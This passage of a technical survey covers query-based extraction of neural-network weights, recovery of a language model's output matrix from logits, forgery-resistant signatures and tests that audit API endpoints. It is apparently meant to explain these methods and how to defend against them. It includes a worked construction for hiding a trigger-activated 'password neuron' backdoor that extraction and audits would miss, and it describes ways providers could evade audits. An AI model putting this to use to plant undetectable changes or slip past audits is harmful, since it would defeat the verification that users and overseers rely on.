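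Newer attacks go deeper, or get by with less. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, dropped the usual assumption that the attacker knows how many layers and neurons there are. The networks in this table classify handwritten digits, except for the second, which was built for small colour photographs, and LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network:

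| Network | Answers | Queries | Time | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hidden layers of 8 | Raw outputs | 300 million | 1 h 47 min | Error under 0.003% on 75% of inputs | Liu and colleagues |
| 8 hidden layers of 8, photographs | Raw outputs | 930 million | 19.5 h | Error under 0.04% on 74% of inputs | Liu and colleagues |
| 2 hidden layers of 64, architecture unknown | Raw outputs | 8 million | 44 min | Output error under 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Shen and colleagues |
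| 4 hidden layers of 16 | Hard labels | 5.3 billion | 2 min after data collection | Same label on 98.5% of inputs | Ito and colleagues (2026) |
| 6 hidden layers of 16 | Hard labels | 106 billion | Over 1 h after data collection | Same label on 99.9% of inputs | Ito and colleagues (2026) |
| Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | Hard labels | 2.1 billion | 12.7 h | Parameter error under 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Chen and colleagues (2026) |

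Recovering a high share of the weights doesn't guarantee an accurate copy. In the first network, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.7% of the weights that could affect the output, yet the copy was accurate on only three quarters of the inputs. About 93% of that network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, and a single missing weight in a later layer can cause many errors. In the photograph network, one missing weight in the fourth layer mattered on 23% of inputs. With layers of 16 neurons instead of 8, the attack could not get past the seventh layer.

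With hard labels, the attacker can't measure slopes and must use the decision boundary, the surface on which two labels tie. It is flat almost everywhere but bends where it crosses a neuron's crease. The attacker finds two inputs with different labels, repeatedly halves the distance between them to reach the boundary, and follows it to a bend. The attacker can then work out the neuron's weights, up to sign, from the boundary's directions on both sides of several bends. Measuring each direction takes a separate search for each of the 784 input coordinates, so Ito and colleagues (2026) needed about 265,000 queries per bend. They needed 400,000 bends for each six-layer network, which would take more than 33 years at 100 queries a second.

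Chen and colleagues' 2024 attack on hard labels needed exponential time to recover the signs. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues did it in polynomial time by walking along the boundary from a bend. The walk tends to reach a deeper neuron's crease sooner on the side where the target neuron is active, but they needed 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron to be confident of the sign. Ito and colleagues (2026) get the sign from bends the attacker has already collected. On the active side, the neuron's weights contribute to the direction of the boundary, so the boundary's direction is more strongly related to the direction of those weights there. In a test with exact data and 50 bends per neuron, this method got the sign right for 506 of 510 neurons, compared with 337 for the older method. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also recovers signs from the directions of the boundary at these bends.

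Shen and colleagues find a layer's width by guessing, starting from one neuron. If the guess is too high by k, the weight vectors they recover for the next layer end in exactly k zeros. Neurons that never affect the output don't produce these zeros.

Convolutional networks apply the same small grid of weights, or kernel, at every position in an image. Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the 2,550 kernel weights of LeNet-5 from labels alone by pooling evidence from all these positions. The method in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require knowing the architecture. It uses the positions of the non-zero weights to work out the kernel's size and how far it moves at each step. It recovered the architecture of every network tested, both from raw outputs and from hard labels.

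Another variation is PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. An inactive neuron then still affects the output, and the older ways of finding its sign stop working or become unreliable. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), Chen, Dong and colleagues recover the sign and the slope together, and need only the few highest probabilities rather than raw outputs. They also note that attacks based on changes in slope, including the one from 2020, don't work on highly expansive networks, whose layers get much wider from one to the next.

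Some published recoveries used information that an outsider would not have. Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the first layer of a larger network, and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second, but they used the network's true gradients to find the bends. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) disclose that they used gradients, hidden activations and even the true weights. When they stopped using the true weights to find the signs, the recovered signs were less accurate, but the copy still agreed closely with the original. High agreement on test inputs is therefore weak evidence that anyone has recovered the weights.

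### Learning attention from queries

A single attention head is easier to recover than a layer of ReLU neurons. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) study a head that outputs one number, the dot product of a vector v with the usual weighted average of the tokens. The score of token x_i against the last token x_N is x_iᵀWx_N, where W combines the query and key matrices.

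An input with one token always gets an attention weight of 1, so the output is simply x·v, and d such queries reveal all d entries of v. With two tokens, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which the learner can invert. Let the second token be e_j, which has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and the first u + e_j for some vector u. If w_j is the j-th column of W, the output is

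v_j + σ(u·w_j)(u·v)

Suppose v_j = 1, u·v = 2 and the output is 2.5. Then σ(u·w_j) = 0.75, so u·w_j = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which is a linear equation in the unknown column w_j. The learner needs d such equations per column and d² in all, or about 16.8 million for d = 4,096. If the head dimension r is much smaller than d, on the order of r·d queries are enough. Recovery still works when the outputs contain small errors, if the weights meet certain bounds.

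The theorem doesn't extend to several heads without further assumptions, because different weights can then compute the same function. It also assumes that the learner can feed in any vectors and see the head's output directly, and users of a language model can't do either.

### Why hardness results don't rule out the attacks

There are also discouraging results about learning from queries, even for very simple functions. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention singletons, functions that are non-zero on exactly one input, as a class that nobody can learn efficiently from queries alone. One ReLU neuron is enough to compute such a function. On inputs of zeros and ones,

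g(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

outputs 1 for the password 101 and 0 for the other seven inputs. A version with 64 digits could take up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ guesses.

If the tester can send any real numbers, they can read the same neuron's password one digit per query. The inputs (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) produce 2, 0 and 2, so the digits are 1, 0 and 1. A 64-digit password takes 64 queries. Much of the attacks' power comes from such inputs, which no ordinary user would send.

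The other difference is which networks the results cover. A hardness result means that any efficient method fails on some network in a class, like the ones Jagielski and colleagues built to output zero almost everywhere. The attacks only need to work on the networks researchers try them on, which mostly come from ordinary training. According to Bhattamishra and colleagues, the known efficient methods for ReLU networks with one hidden layer typically guarantee either an approximate copy for a particular distribution of inputs, or exact weights if the network has a suitable structure.

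### Where recovery stops

The attacks are much less effective when the attacker can't choose inputs freely. Liu and colleagues (2025) let each input coordinate range from −1,000 to 1,000, partly because more neurons never switch in a smaller region. An interface that accepts only valid images would rule out most of that range. If inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the 64-digit password neuron is active on less than one part in 10⁸⁹ of the possible inputs.

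Limited precision is another obstacle, because the raw-output attacks above assume that the network computes in 64-bit arithmetic and that the attacker sees the full result. In the one-neuron example, an error of e in each output can change the measured slope by up to 4e/h. With a step h of 0.0001 and 64-bit errors of around 10⁻¹⁵, this change is negligible. If the outputs are accurate only to 0.001, the error can reach 40, while the true value is 6. A larger step reduces the error but may cross another neuron's crease. Errors also build up because recovering each layer relies on the weights already recovered. Liu and colleagues name floating-point error as the main limit on their complete attack.

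Deeper networks are harder to extract because some of their neurons almost never switch between active and inactive. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained networks with 20 layers and measured how often each neuron was active on random inputs. The probability of the rarest state, active or inactive, fell exponentially with depth. If a neuron is active with probability p, two random inputs fall on different sides of its crease with probability 2p(1 − p), and the number of bends the attack found for a neuron was roughly proportional to that probability. An attack that appears polynomial in theory may therefore need exponentially many queries to recover the neurons that switch least often.

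A copier can ignore neurons that are almost always off, but leaving out neurons that are almost always on causes errors in every later layer. Ito and colleagues (2025) recover the combined effect of these neurons from creases in the next layer. Their copy is correct as long as the neurons stay on, which they do with overwhelming probability.

Recovery can also miss weights that matter on many inputs. If neuron A is off at every switching point of neuron B, those points provide no information about the weight from A to B, even if both neurons are active together elsewhere. Liu and colleagues (2025) found such a weight that mattered on 11% of inputs. Anyone comparing a few hundred outputs with a reference would probably notice a large change to that weight.

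### Hiding a change in a neuron that hardly ever switches

Somebody planting a change can build a neuron that no realistic search will find, even with real-valued inputs. The password neuron above was easy to expose because large inputs overwhelmed it. Two ordinary ReLU neurons per input prevent this:

c(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

This function is 0 for negative x, 1 for x above 1, and x itself in between. If the password neuron receives c(x₁), …, c(x₆₄) instead of the raw inputs, an input value of 64 or a million has the same effect as 1. The attacker then connects the password neuron to the original network's output with any weight they like.

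The addition takes 128 clipping neurons and one password neuron. On inputs drawn uniformly from Liu and colleagues' range, the password neuron is active with a probability of about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is the change's trigger mass. The attack in the table with the most queries used 106 billion, and that many random inputs would have about a 1 in 175 million chance of activating the password neuron. Searching along straight lines isn't much better, because a line through 64 dimensions passes through at most 65 of the 2⁶⁴ combinations of coordinate signs.

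The clipping neurons switch all the time, but they are connected only to the password neuron, so they leave no crease in the output while that neuron is off. A recovery attack would almost certainly return the original network, with weights that match the reference to the last reliable digit. The change needs no cryptography and is not disguised from anyone who can read the weights.

If the architecture is fixed, an attacker can make the change in neurons that are already rarely active. Ito and colleagues (2026) recovered every neuron in their test networks except those active on at most 1% of random inputs. Their copy would miss a change confined to such a neuron's outgoing weights, though a simple comparison of outputs could still find the change if the neuron were active on 1% of inputs.

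### The distance to a language model

The largest complete recovery that Liu and colleagues (2025) list is still the 100,000-parameter network from 2020. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in a language model has 168 times as many parameters, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion, has about four million times as many. That model is also more than 300,000 times larger than the 1.2-million-parameter network whose weights the researchers knew except for their signs.

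Faster computers alone won't close this gap, because most language models use smooth activation functions, which have no crease to find. They also have attention and normalization between the layers, accept only tokens, and usually run at much lower precision than 64 bits. Nobody has recovered all the weights of a production language model from its answers. The only part recovered so far is the final layer, a small part of the model that computes the scores as a linear function of the last hidden vector.

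## What a language model's scores reveal about its final layer

The last step of a language model is usually a single matrix multiplication. For each prompt, the earlier layers produce a hidden vector h of length d, the model's width. Multiplying h by the output matrix W gives z = Wh, a vector with one logit for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. Because d can be a few thousand and v 100,000 or more, the logits can't all vary independently. The dependencies among them reveal most of W.

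Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its output matrix has the rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 0). A hidden vector (a, b) then gives the logits 2a, b, −a − b and −a. The fourth logit is always minus half the first, and the third is always the fourth minus the second, so all the model's logit vectors lie in one plane within a four-dimensional space. For a model of any width d, with output matrix W and hidden vector h, the logit vector Wh is a weighted sum of the d columns of W. It therefore always lies in the subspace that those columns span, which has at most d dimensions.

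| Prompt | Hidden vector (not visible to users) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 10, 0, −5, −5 |
| B | (0, 5) | 0, 5, −5, 0 |
| C | (3, 4) | 6, 4, −7, −3 |

The logits for C are 0.6 times those for A plus 0.8 times those for B, so the third prompt adds no new direction. In a large model, we count directions by computing singular values, which measure how far the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For this table they are 16.0, 7.3 and 0. Two are above zero, so the width is 2.

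### From logits to the output matrix

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently described this method in March 2024. The attacker sends somewhat more than d different prompts, stacks the logit vectors into a matrix and looks for a sudden drop in its singular values, which rounding keeps from reaching exactly zero. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and got the width right to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because its hidden vectors span only 757 dimensions at the precision they used.

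The same data give the output matrix W, up to multiplication by an unknown invertible d × d matrix G. In the example, an attacker could write the logits for A and C as the two columns of a matrix. This matrix equals WG, where the columns of G are the hidden vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4), which the attacker never sees. No method can recover W exactly from the logits, because a transformer's weights can be rotated without changing its outputs. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, W has about 410 million entries and G about 17 million, so the logits determine roughly 96% of the degrees of freedom in W.

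### Costs and countermeasures

No commercial interface returned complete logit vectors, but OpenAI's returned five log-probabilities and let users add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, which was enough to recover the logits up to an unknown constant. Suppose an interface returns the top two log-probabilities, and the attacker adds 20 to the third token's logit on prompt C. That logit rises from −7 to 13, and the first token, whose logit is 6, becomes second. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both, so their log-probabilities differ by 7. Subtracting the bias of 20 shows that the third token's original logit is 13 below the first's. Repeating this for every token gives all the logits relative to the top one, and subtracting their mean removes the unknown constant.

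With five log-probabilities, one of which serves as the reference, each query yields four logits. A full vector for 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. To find the width, an attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than d tokens. Carlini and colleagues tested five models with OpenAI's permission:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
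| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 6,000 vectors from gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two, and that faulty outputs had inflated their estimate.

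Google and then OpenAI restricted the use of biases together with log-probabilities before the attack became public, according to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Anthropic had never offered biases, so its models were not vulnerable. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user noticed that from March 3 a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned. Log-probabilities have since become scarcer. According to an OpenAI error message quoted in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support them, although a user in a third thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, still got them with reasoning effort set to "none".

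These restrictions mean the attack needs more queries, but they do not rule it out. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model chooses that one instead. The bias at which this happens gives the difference between the two tokens' logits. The best version that Carlini and colleagues tested needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. OpenAI's help page still describes biases from −100 to 100 for supported models.

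A provider could also add noise to the logits. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, point out that an attacker can average away fresh noise by repeating each prompt. They propose distorting the logits and adding noise computed from the hidden vector with a secret key, so that a repeated prompt always gets the same noise. This would also make it harder for an honest tester to check the subspace.

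### An ellipse that is hard to forge

Almost all current language models normalize the hidden vector just before the output matrix. RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, which puts them all on a sphere. The learned scaling and the output matrix then stretch and rotate this sphere into an ellipsoid, a many-dimensional ellipse, and some models also add a shift that moves it. In the small example, every hidden vector has length 5, so a² + b² = 25 and the first two logits always satisfy (z₁/2)² + z₂² = 25. For prompt C, the two terms are 9 and 16.

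In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) use the ellipse to identify models. Someone who knows a model's final layer can take one complete vector of log-probabilities, reverse the stretching and check whether the result has the right length. They tested outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss, after first moving each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces so that the subspace alone could not identify the source. The outputs were always several orders of magnitude closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint, a copy saved during training.

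The subspace is easy to imitate. Anyone who had seen two of the four-token model's outputs could have produced the vector (12, 7, −13, −6), which obeys both of the model's linear rules. But this vector isn't on the ellipse, because (12/2)² + 7² is 85 rather than 25. The only known way to produce new points on an ellipse is to work out the whole ellipse first, which means finding d(d + 3)/2 coefficients, where d is the model's width. That takes five outputs for a width of 2 and about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096.

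If each query reveals only a few log-probabilities, the number of queries grows as d³ log d, where d is the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) estimated that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting the ellipse to the data then takes time proportional to d⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. They timed the fit for widths up to 256 on 64 processors and extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for the 70-billion-parameter model.

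That is a very long extrapolation, and they say it is only meant to give an intuition. They also can't rule out an undiscovered shortcut. Still, the gap in difficulty between checking a signature and forging one is large enough to be useful. They suggest that providers could give their ellipse to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes over whether a model produced a particular output. This would need some care, because a forger could splice together genuine outputs saved from earlier queries.

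### Token rankings

Many interfaces hide log-probabilities, but users can often still find out how the tokens rank by probability. A user who can ban tokens can request the top token, ban it, and repeat to get the next one. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) show in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that these rankings also identify the output matrix.

Four tokens have 24 possible orders, but the example model can produce only 12 of them. For example, it can never rank the first and fourth tokens in the top two places. Their logits are 2a and −a, and the other two logits are b and −a − b. If a is positive, −a is lower than 2a, so the other two logits would both have to be below −a. That would require b to be both below −a and above 0, which is impossible. A negative a leads to a similar contradiction. If a is zero, the first and fourth logits are both 0, and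 the other two are b and −b, so at least one of those is 0 or higher. As models grow, the share of orders they can produce shrinks extremely fast. Given W and a ranking, a standard optimization method (linear programming) can check whether any hidden vector would produce that ranking.

Finlayson and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive the rankings are by taking 100 complete rankings from Pythia 70M, a small open model, and then changing the model by a single training step. No weight moved by more than 0.000122, yet the changed model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings. The top of a ranking is often enough to tell models apart. For half the rankings, the first 370 or so places ruled out a sister model trained on slightly different data. For one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, ruling out its Instruct version took the first 2,481 places, and each check at that size took two to three minutes.

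Finding a matrix that fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard, like deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent. This is stronger evidence of difficulty than exists for the ellipse, where the known computation time is only polynomial. But it is a worst-case result, and nobody knows how hard typical instances are. In a small experiment, the researchers tried to fit a 128 × 64 matrix to 48 rankings. Three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the resulting matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original matrix.

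Complete rankings leak an approximate copy of the output matrix, because tokens whose ranks tend to rise and fall together have similar rows in W. The copy is too rough to use for forging the signature. Providers can prevent this leak by revealing only about the top d places, which would still be enough to distinguish all but nearly identical models.

### Information in the rounding

The methods above recover logits only up to a common shift, which log-probabilities hide. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that computer arithmetic can also reveal this shift. Computers store numbers with limited digits, and the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two. Whether a small bias added to a logit survives rounding therefore depends on the logit's size.

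Their example compares the logits (30, 28) with (29.875, 27.875), which give identical probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first token and 4 + 3·2⁻²¹ to the second, so that the second should be ahead by a tiny amount in both cases:

| Original logits | First token after bias | Second token after bias and rounding | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 28 | 32 | 32 (the small excess is lost) | First, if it has priority in ties |
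| 29.875, 27.875 | 31.875 | 31.875 + 2⁻¹⁹ (the small excess is rounded up) | Second |

The attacker sees only which token the model chose. By varying the biases, Chen and Gong recover two original logits exactly in at most 52 queries, if the attacker knows the logits' approximate range and the model computes the same logits each time. An extended version of the method succeeded on all 128 prompts they tried with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, in each of three widely used serving systems. An attacker who also knows the relative logits can compute the whole logit vector from one recovered value.

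This leak exposes the addition of the same vector to every row of the output matrix, a change that ordinary log-probabilities never show. Whether two sets of weights are functionally equivalent can therefore depend on how the serving software does its arithmetic. A provider can close the leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the biases.

Rounding can also reveal which number format a provider uses for a model's logits. Log-probabilities are the logits minus a shared constant, so a tester can search for a constant that, when added back to each one, gives only values that a particular format can represent. Using just 20 log-probabilities from one call, Zhang, Rando and colleagues found in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. A switch in format would show that the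 provider had changed something about how it serves the model, though not necessarily the weights.

### Changes that leave the signature intact

Forgery resistance offers little protection against someone who alters the model. They have the weights, so they can change other layers and leave the final layer as it is, and every output will still carry the genuine signature.

Suppose someone retrains the earlier layers of the four-token model so that prompt C produces the hidden vector (−3, 4) instead of (3, 4). The logits change from (6, 4, −7, −3) to (−6, 4, −1, 3), so the model's answer changes from the first token to the second. The fourth logit is still minus half the first, the third is still the fourth minus the second, and (−6/2)² + 4² is still 25, so the output has moved to another point on the same ellipse. Suppose instead that they change only the last two rows of W, to (−1, −1.5)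 and (−1, 0.5). Prompt C then gives (6, 4, −9, −1), which has the same top token as the original model's output but breaks both linear rules.

So the signatures can catch a tiny change to the output matrix and miss a drastic change anywhere else:

| Change | Subspace | Ellipse | Possible rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that updates the output matrix | Moves | Moves | Change |
| Doubling every entry of the output matrix | Same | Doubles in size | Same |
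| Swapping the two columns of W in the example | Same | Same | Same |
| Training or planting a backdoor in earlier layers only | Same | Same | Same |
| Quantizing everything except the output matrix | Same | Same | Same |
| Changing a hidden prompt | Same | Same | Same |

Finlayson and colleagues (2026) define the ranking signature by the output matrix alone. A ranking counts as possible if any hidden vector at all would produce it, so changes to earlier layers cannot affect the signature. Their claim that any change to the weights alters the signature completely is therefore too strong. Their single training step changed the signature because it also changed the output matrix.

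In a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the output matrix has 128,256 × 8,192 entries, or about 1.5% of the model's parameters. Many lightweight fine-tuning methods leave this matrix unchanged. Quantization often does too, so Finlayson and colleagues (2025) expect it not to change the ellipse. That makes the signature robust for tracing a model's origin, but it also means the test misses quantization, one of the most common changes providers make.

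Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the recovery to the layer below, because that layer is not linear. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that missing information is part of the obstacle. In a small artificial model with a width of 64, the inputs to one block varied in only 8 directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in its first matrix could change freely without affecting any output. Real models may use far more of their directions, so this share may not hold for them.

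A mismatch shows that the final layer or the processing of its scores has changed, but routine retraining could be the cause. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) note that somebody passing off an open model as their own could fine-tune it slightly to escape detection. A provider can also fake the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding extra columns to the output matrix and feeding them random noise.

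A match identifies a family of models that share a final layer, including every fine-tuned or backdoored version that keeps that layer unchanged. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the subspace doesn't, Finlayson and colleagues (2024) infer that the provider has changed either a hidden prompt or some weights in earlier layers. Noticing this change requires reference logits for the same prompt.

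## Comparing a model with a trusted reference

A tester can save the exact logits that a trusted model gives for one prompt, then later send the same prompt to an endpoint and compare the results. For most modern language models, if someone has changed the weights in the meantime, the logits will differ with probability one unless someone deliberately made them match.

### Why almost any prompt shows an ordinary change

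The argument rests on a property of real-analytic functions, which are functions that can be written as a convergent power series around every point, such as polynomials and exponentials. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a transformer's last hidden vector is a real-analytic function of its weights as long as its activation function is real-analytic, which is true of tanh and the widely used GELU. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also lists SiLU, the activation function in the Llama models, as real-analytic.

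Both papers use this to show that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden vector. The same argument applies to one prompt and two sets of weights. Fix the prompt x and the original weights θ, and let D(θ′) be the squared distance between the logits that θ′ and θ give for x. D is real-analytic in θ′, so either D is zero for every θ′, which would mean that the logits for x don't depend on the weights, or the set of weights that reproduce the original logits has zero volume. A random change to all the weights therefore alters the logits for x with probability 1.

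For changes that aren't random, such as fine-tuning, pruning and quantization, we can treat the original weights as random. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient descent step is a real-analytic function of the starting weights. The difference between the logits before and after the step is therefore also real-analytic, and it is exactly zero only for a set of starting weights with no volume. The same is true of pruning, which sets some weights to zero, because there are only finitely many ways to choose which ones. It is also true of quantization, which replaces the model with one of finitely many low-precision models, because the originals whose logits exactly match any one of these have no volume. The exceptions are changes to weights that the model doesn't use for the prompt. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, for example, retraining only the input embedding of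 one rare token doesn't affect the logits for any prompt without that token.

Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 coding examples, then tested for the change using prompts from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, or 42 training steps, their test already detected the change more than half the time.

### Where the argument fails

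ReLU isn't real-analytic, because it is flat on one side of zero and rises on the other. A single neuron with bias b and outgoing weight v, given the input 0, outputs v·ln(1 + e^b) if it uses softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. This is 0.627 for v = 2 and b = −1. Other pairs (b, v) also give 0.627, but they lie on a curve with no area. If the neuron uses ReLU, it outputs v·ReLU(b), which is zero for every negative b, so half of all possible pairs (b, v) give the same output.

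With a smooth activation, the outputs are guaranteed to differ, but the difference may be too small to measure. GELU(−10) is about −7.6 × 10⁻²³, so a neuron that is firmly off still contributes something to the exact output, but 16-bit arithmetic will round that contribution away. Real weights are also rounded, so a model has only finitely many possible settings, and "no volume" describes an idealised model whose weights can take any real value. If the interface returns only sampled tokens, the tester never sees the exact logits.

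The argument also doesn't rule out a hidden change by somebody who knows the prompt. In the four-token model from the previous section, prompt C produces the hidden vector (3, 4). Adding (4, −3) to the first row of the output matrix changes that row from (2, 0) to (6, −3), but adds 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0 to the first logit for prompt C. All the logits for prompt C stay the same, while the first logit for prompt A rises from 10 to 30.

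Sontag's *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* shows how many experiments (the counterpart of prompts) are enough to rule out every such trick when a system's response is a real-analytic function of r parameters and of inputs from a continuous range. If measurements are exact, 2r + 1 randomly chosen experiments will, with probability 1, distinguish any two parameter settings that some experiment could distinguish. A pair of settings has 2r coordinates, and each experiment on which the two agree imposes an equation that removes one dimension from the set of possible pairs. After 2r experiments a few isolated pairs may be left, and one more experiment removes them. If one of the settings is a known reference, only r coordinates are free, so r + 1 experiments are enough.

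For an 8-billion-parameter model, that would be about 8 billion measurements, and the test would work even against a carefully chosen change. But the theorem's conditions don't hold for language models, which accept only discrete tokens and return rounded answers. The theorem also fails for ReLU. Suppose a model responds to an input u with ReLU(u − a), where the threshold a is unknown. If the largest input in the test is 100, thresholds of 200 and 300 both give zero every time, so no finite set of inputs can distinguish all thresholds. Sontag gives a similar counterexample that is infinitely differentiable but not real-analytic. The password neuron described earlier also relies on ReLU being flat below its threshold. With a smooth activation, the neuron would slightly change the output at every input, but whoever builds it can make that change smaller than the rounding error.

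### Comparing whole answers

When the interface returns only text, the tester can use Gao and colleagues' two-sample test. The tester uses 25 prompts, each with an instruction to continue a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. The tester samples both the endpoint and the reference at a temperature of 1, collecting an average of ten completions per prompt from each, with a limit of 50 tokens per completion.

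The test then counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. If the endpoint and the reference are the same model, a completion from one should match a completion from the other as often as two completions from the same source match each other. Let k be the number of matching positions, let y and y′ be completions from the reference P, and let u and u′ be completions from the endpoint Q. The statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

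MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2·E[k(y, u)]

In the three-token example from the first section, the probabilities change from P = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to Q = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Two tokens drawn from P match with probability 0.46, two from Q with probability 0.38, and one from each with probability 0.41, so the MMD is 0.46 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.02. To set a threshold, the tester can pool all the completions, split them at random into two groups many times, and compute the MMD for each split. The tester then reports a change if the MMD between the original groups is larger than 95% of these values.

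Counting matches position by position makes the test efficient, but it misses differences that leave the token probabilities at each position unchanged. Suppose the reference answers AA or BB with equal probability, while the endpoint answers AA, AB, BA or BB with equal probability. Both produce A half the time at each position, so the MMD is zero, even though the endpoint answers AB or BA half the time and the reference never does.

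In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When the tester could compare only characters rather than tokens, as with most commercial interfaces, the test detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

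Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and counted an endpoint as deviating only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints deviated, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which one of the researchers co-founded, passed every test even though it disclosed using quantization. It was one of only two providers to disclose optimizations that could change the output. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a provider is serving unmodified weights.

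Sending each prompt ten times also creates a pattern that a dishonest provider could recognise and use to reroute the test queries. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each of 100 prompts only once. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT. The tester also generates 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted local copy of the model.

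For every answer, the local copy computes how far down its own list of likely next tokens each token was. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up entirely of the model's top choices scores zero. The tester then works out what fraction of the 100 local answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint serves the same model, these fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n fractions sorted from smallest to largest, r₁ to r_n, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

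ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Four evenly spaced fractions (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a statistic of 0.02, the lowest possible value for n = 4. If the endpoint's answers are consistently less typical, say 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the statistic rises to 0.38. The 5% threshold is about 0.46 for large n, so four answers like these wouldn't be enough to report a change, but a hundred with the same pattern easily would.

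Zhu and colleagues gave their test and the MMD test the same budget of 100 calls to the endpoint. They let the endpoint answer a varying share of the calls with a quantized model and averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0 to 100%:

| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, MMD | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
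| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

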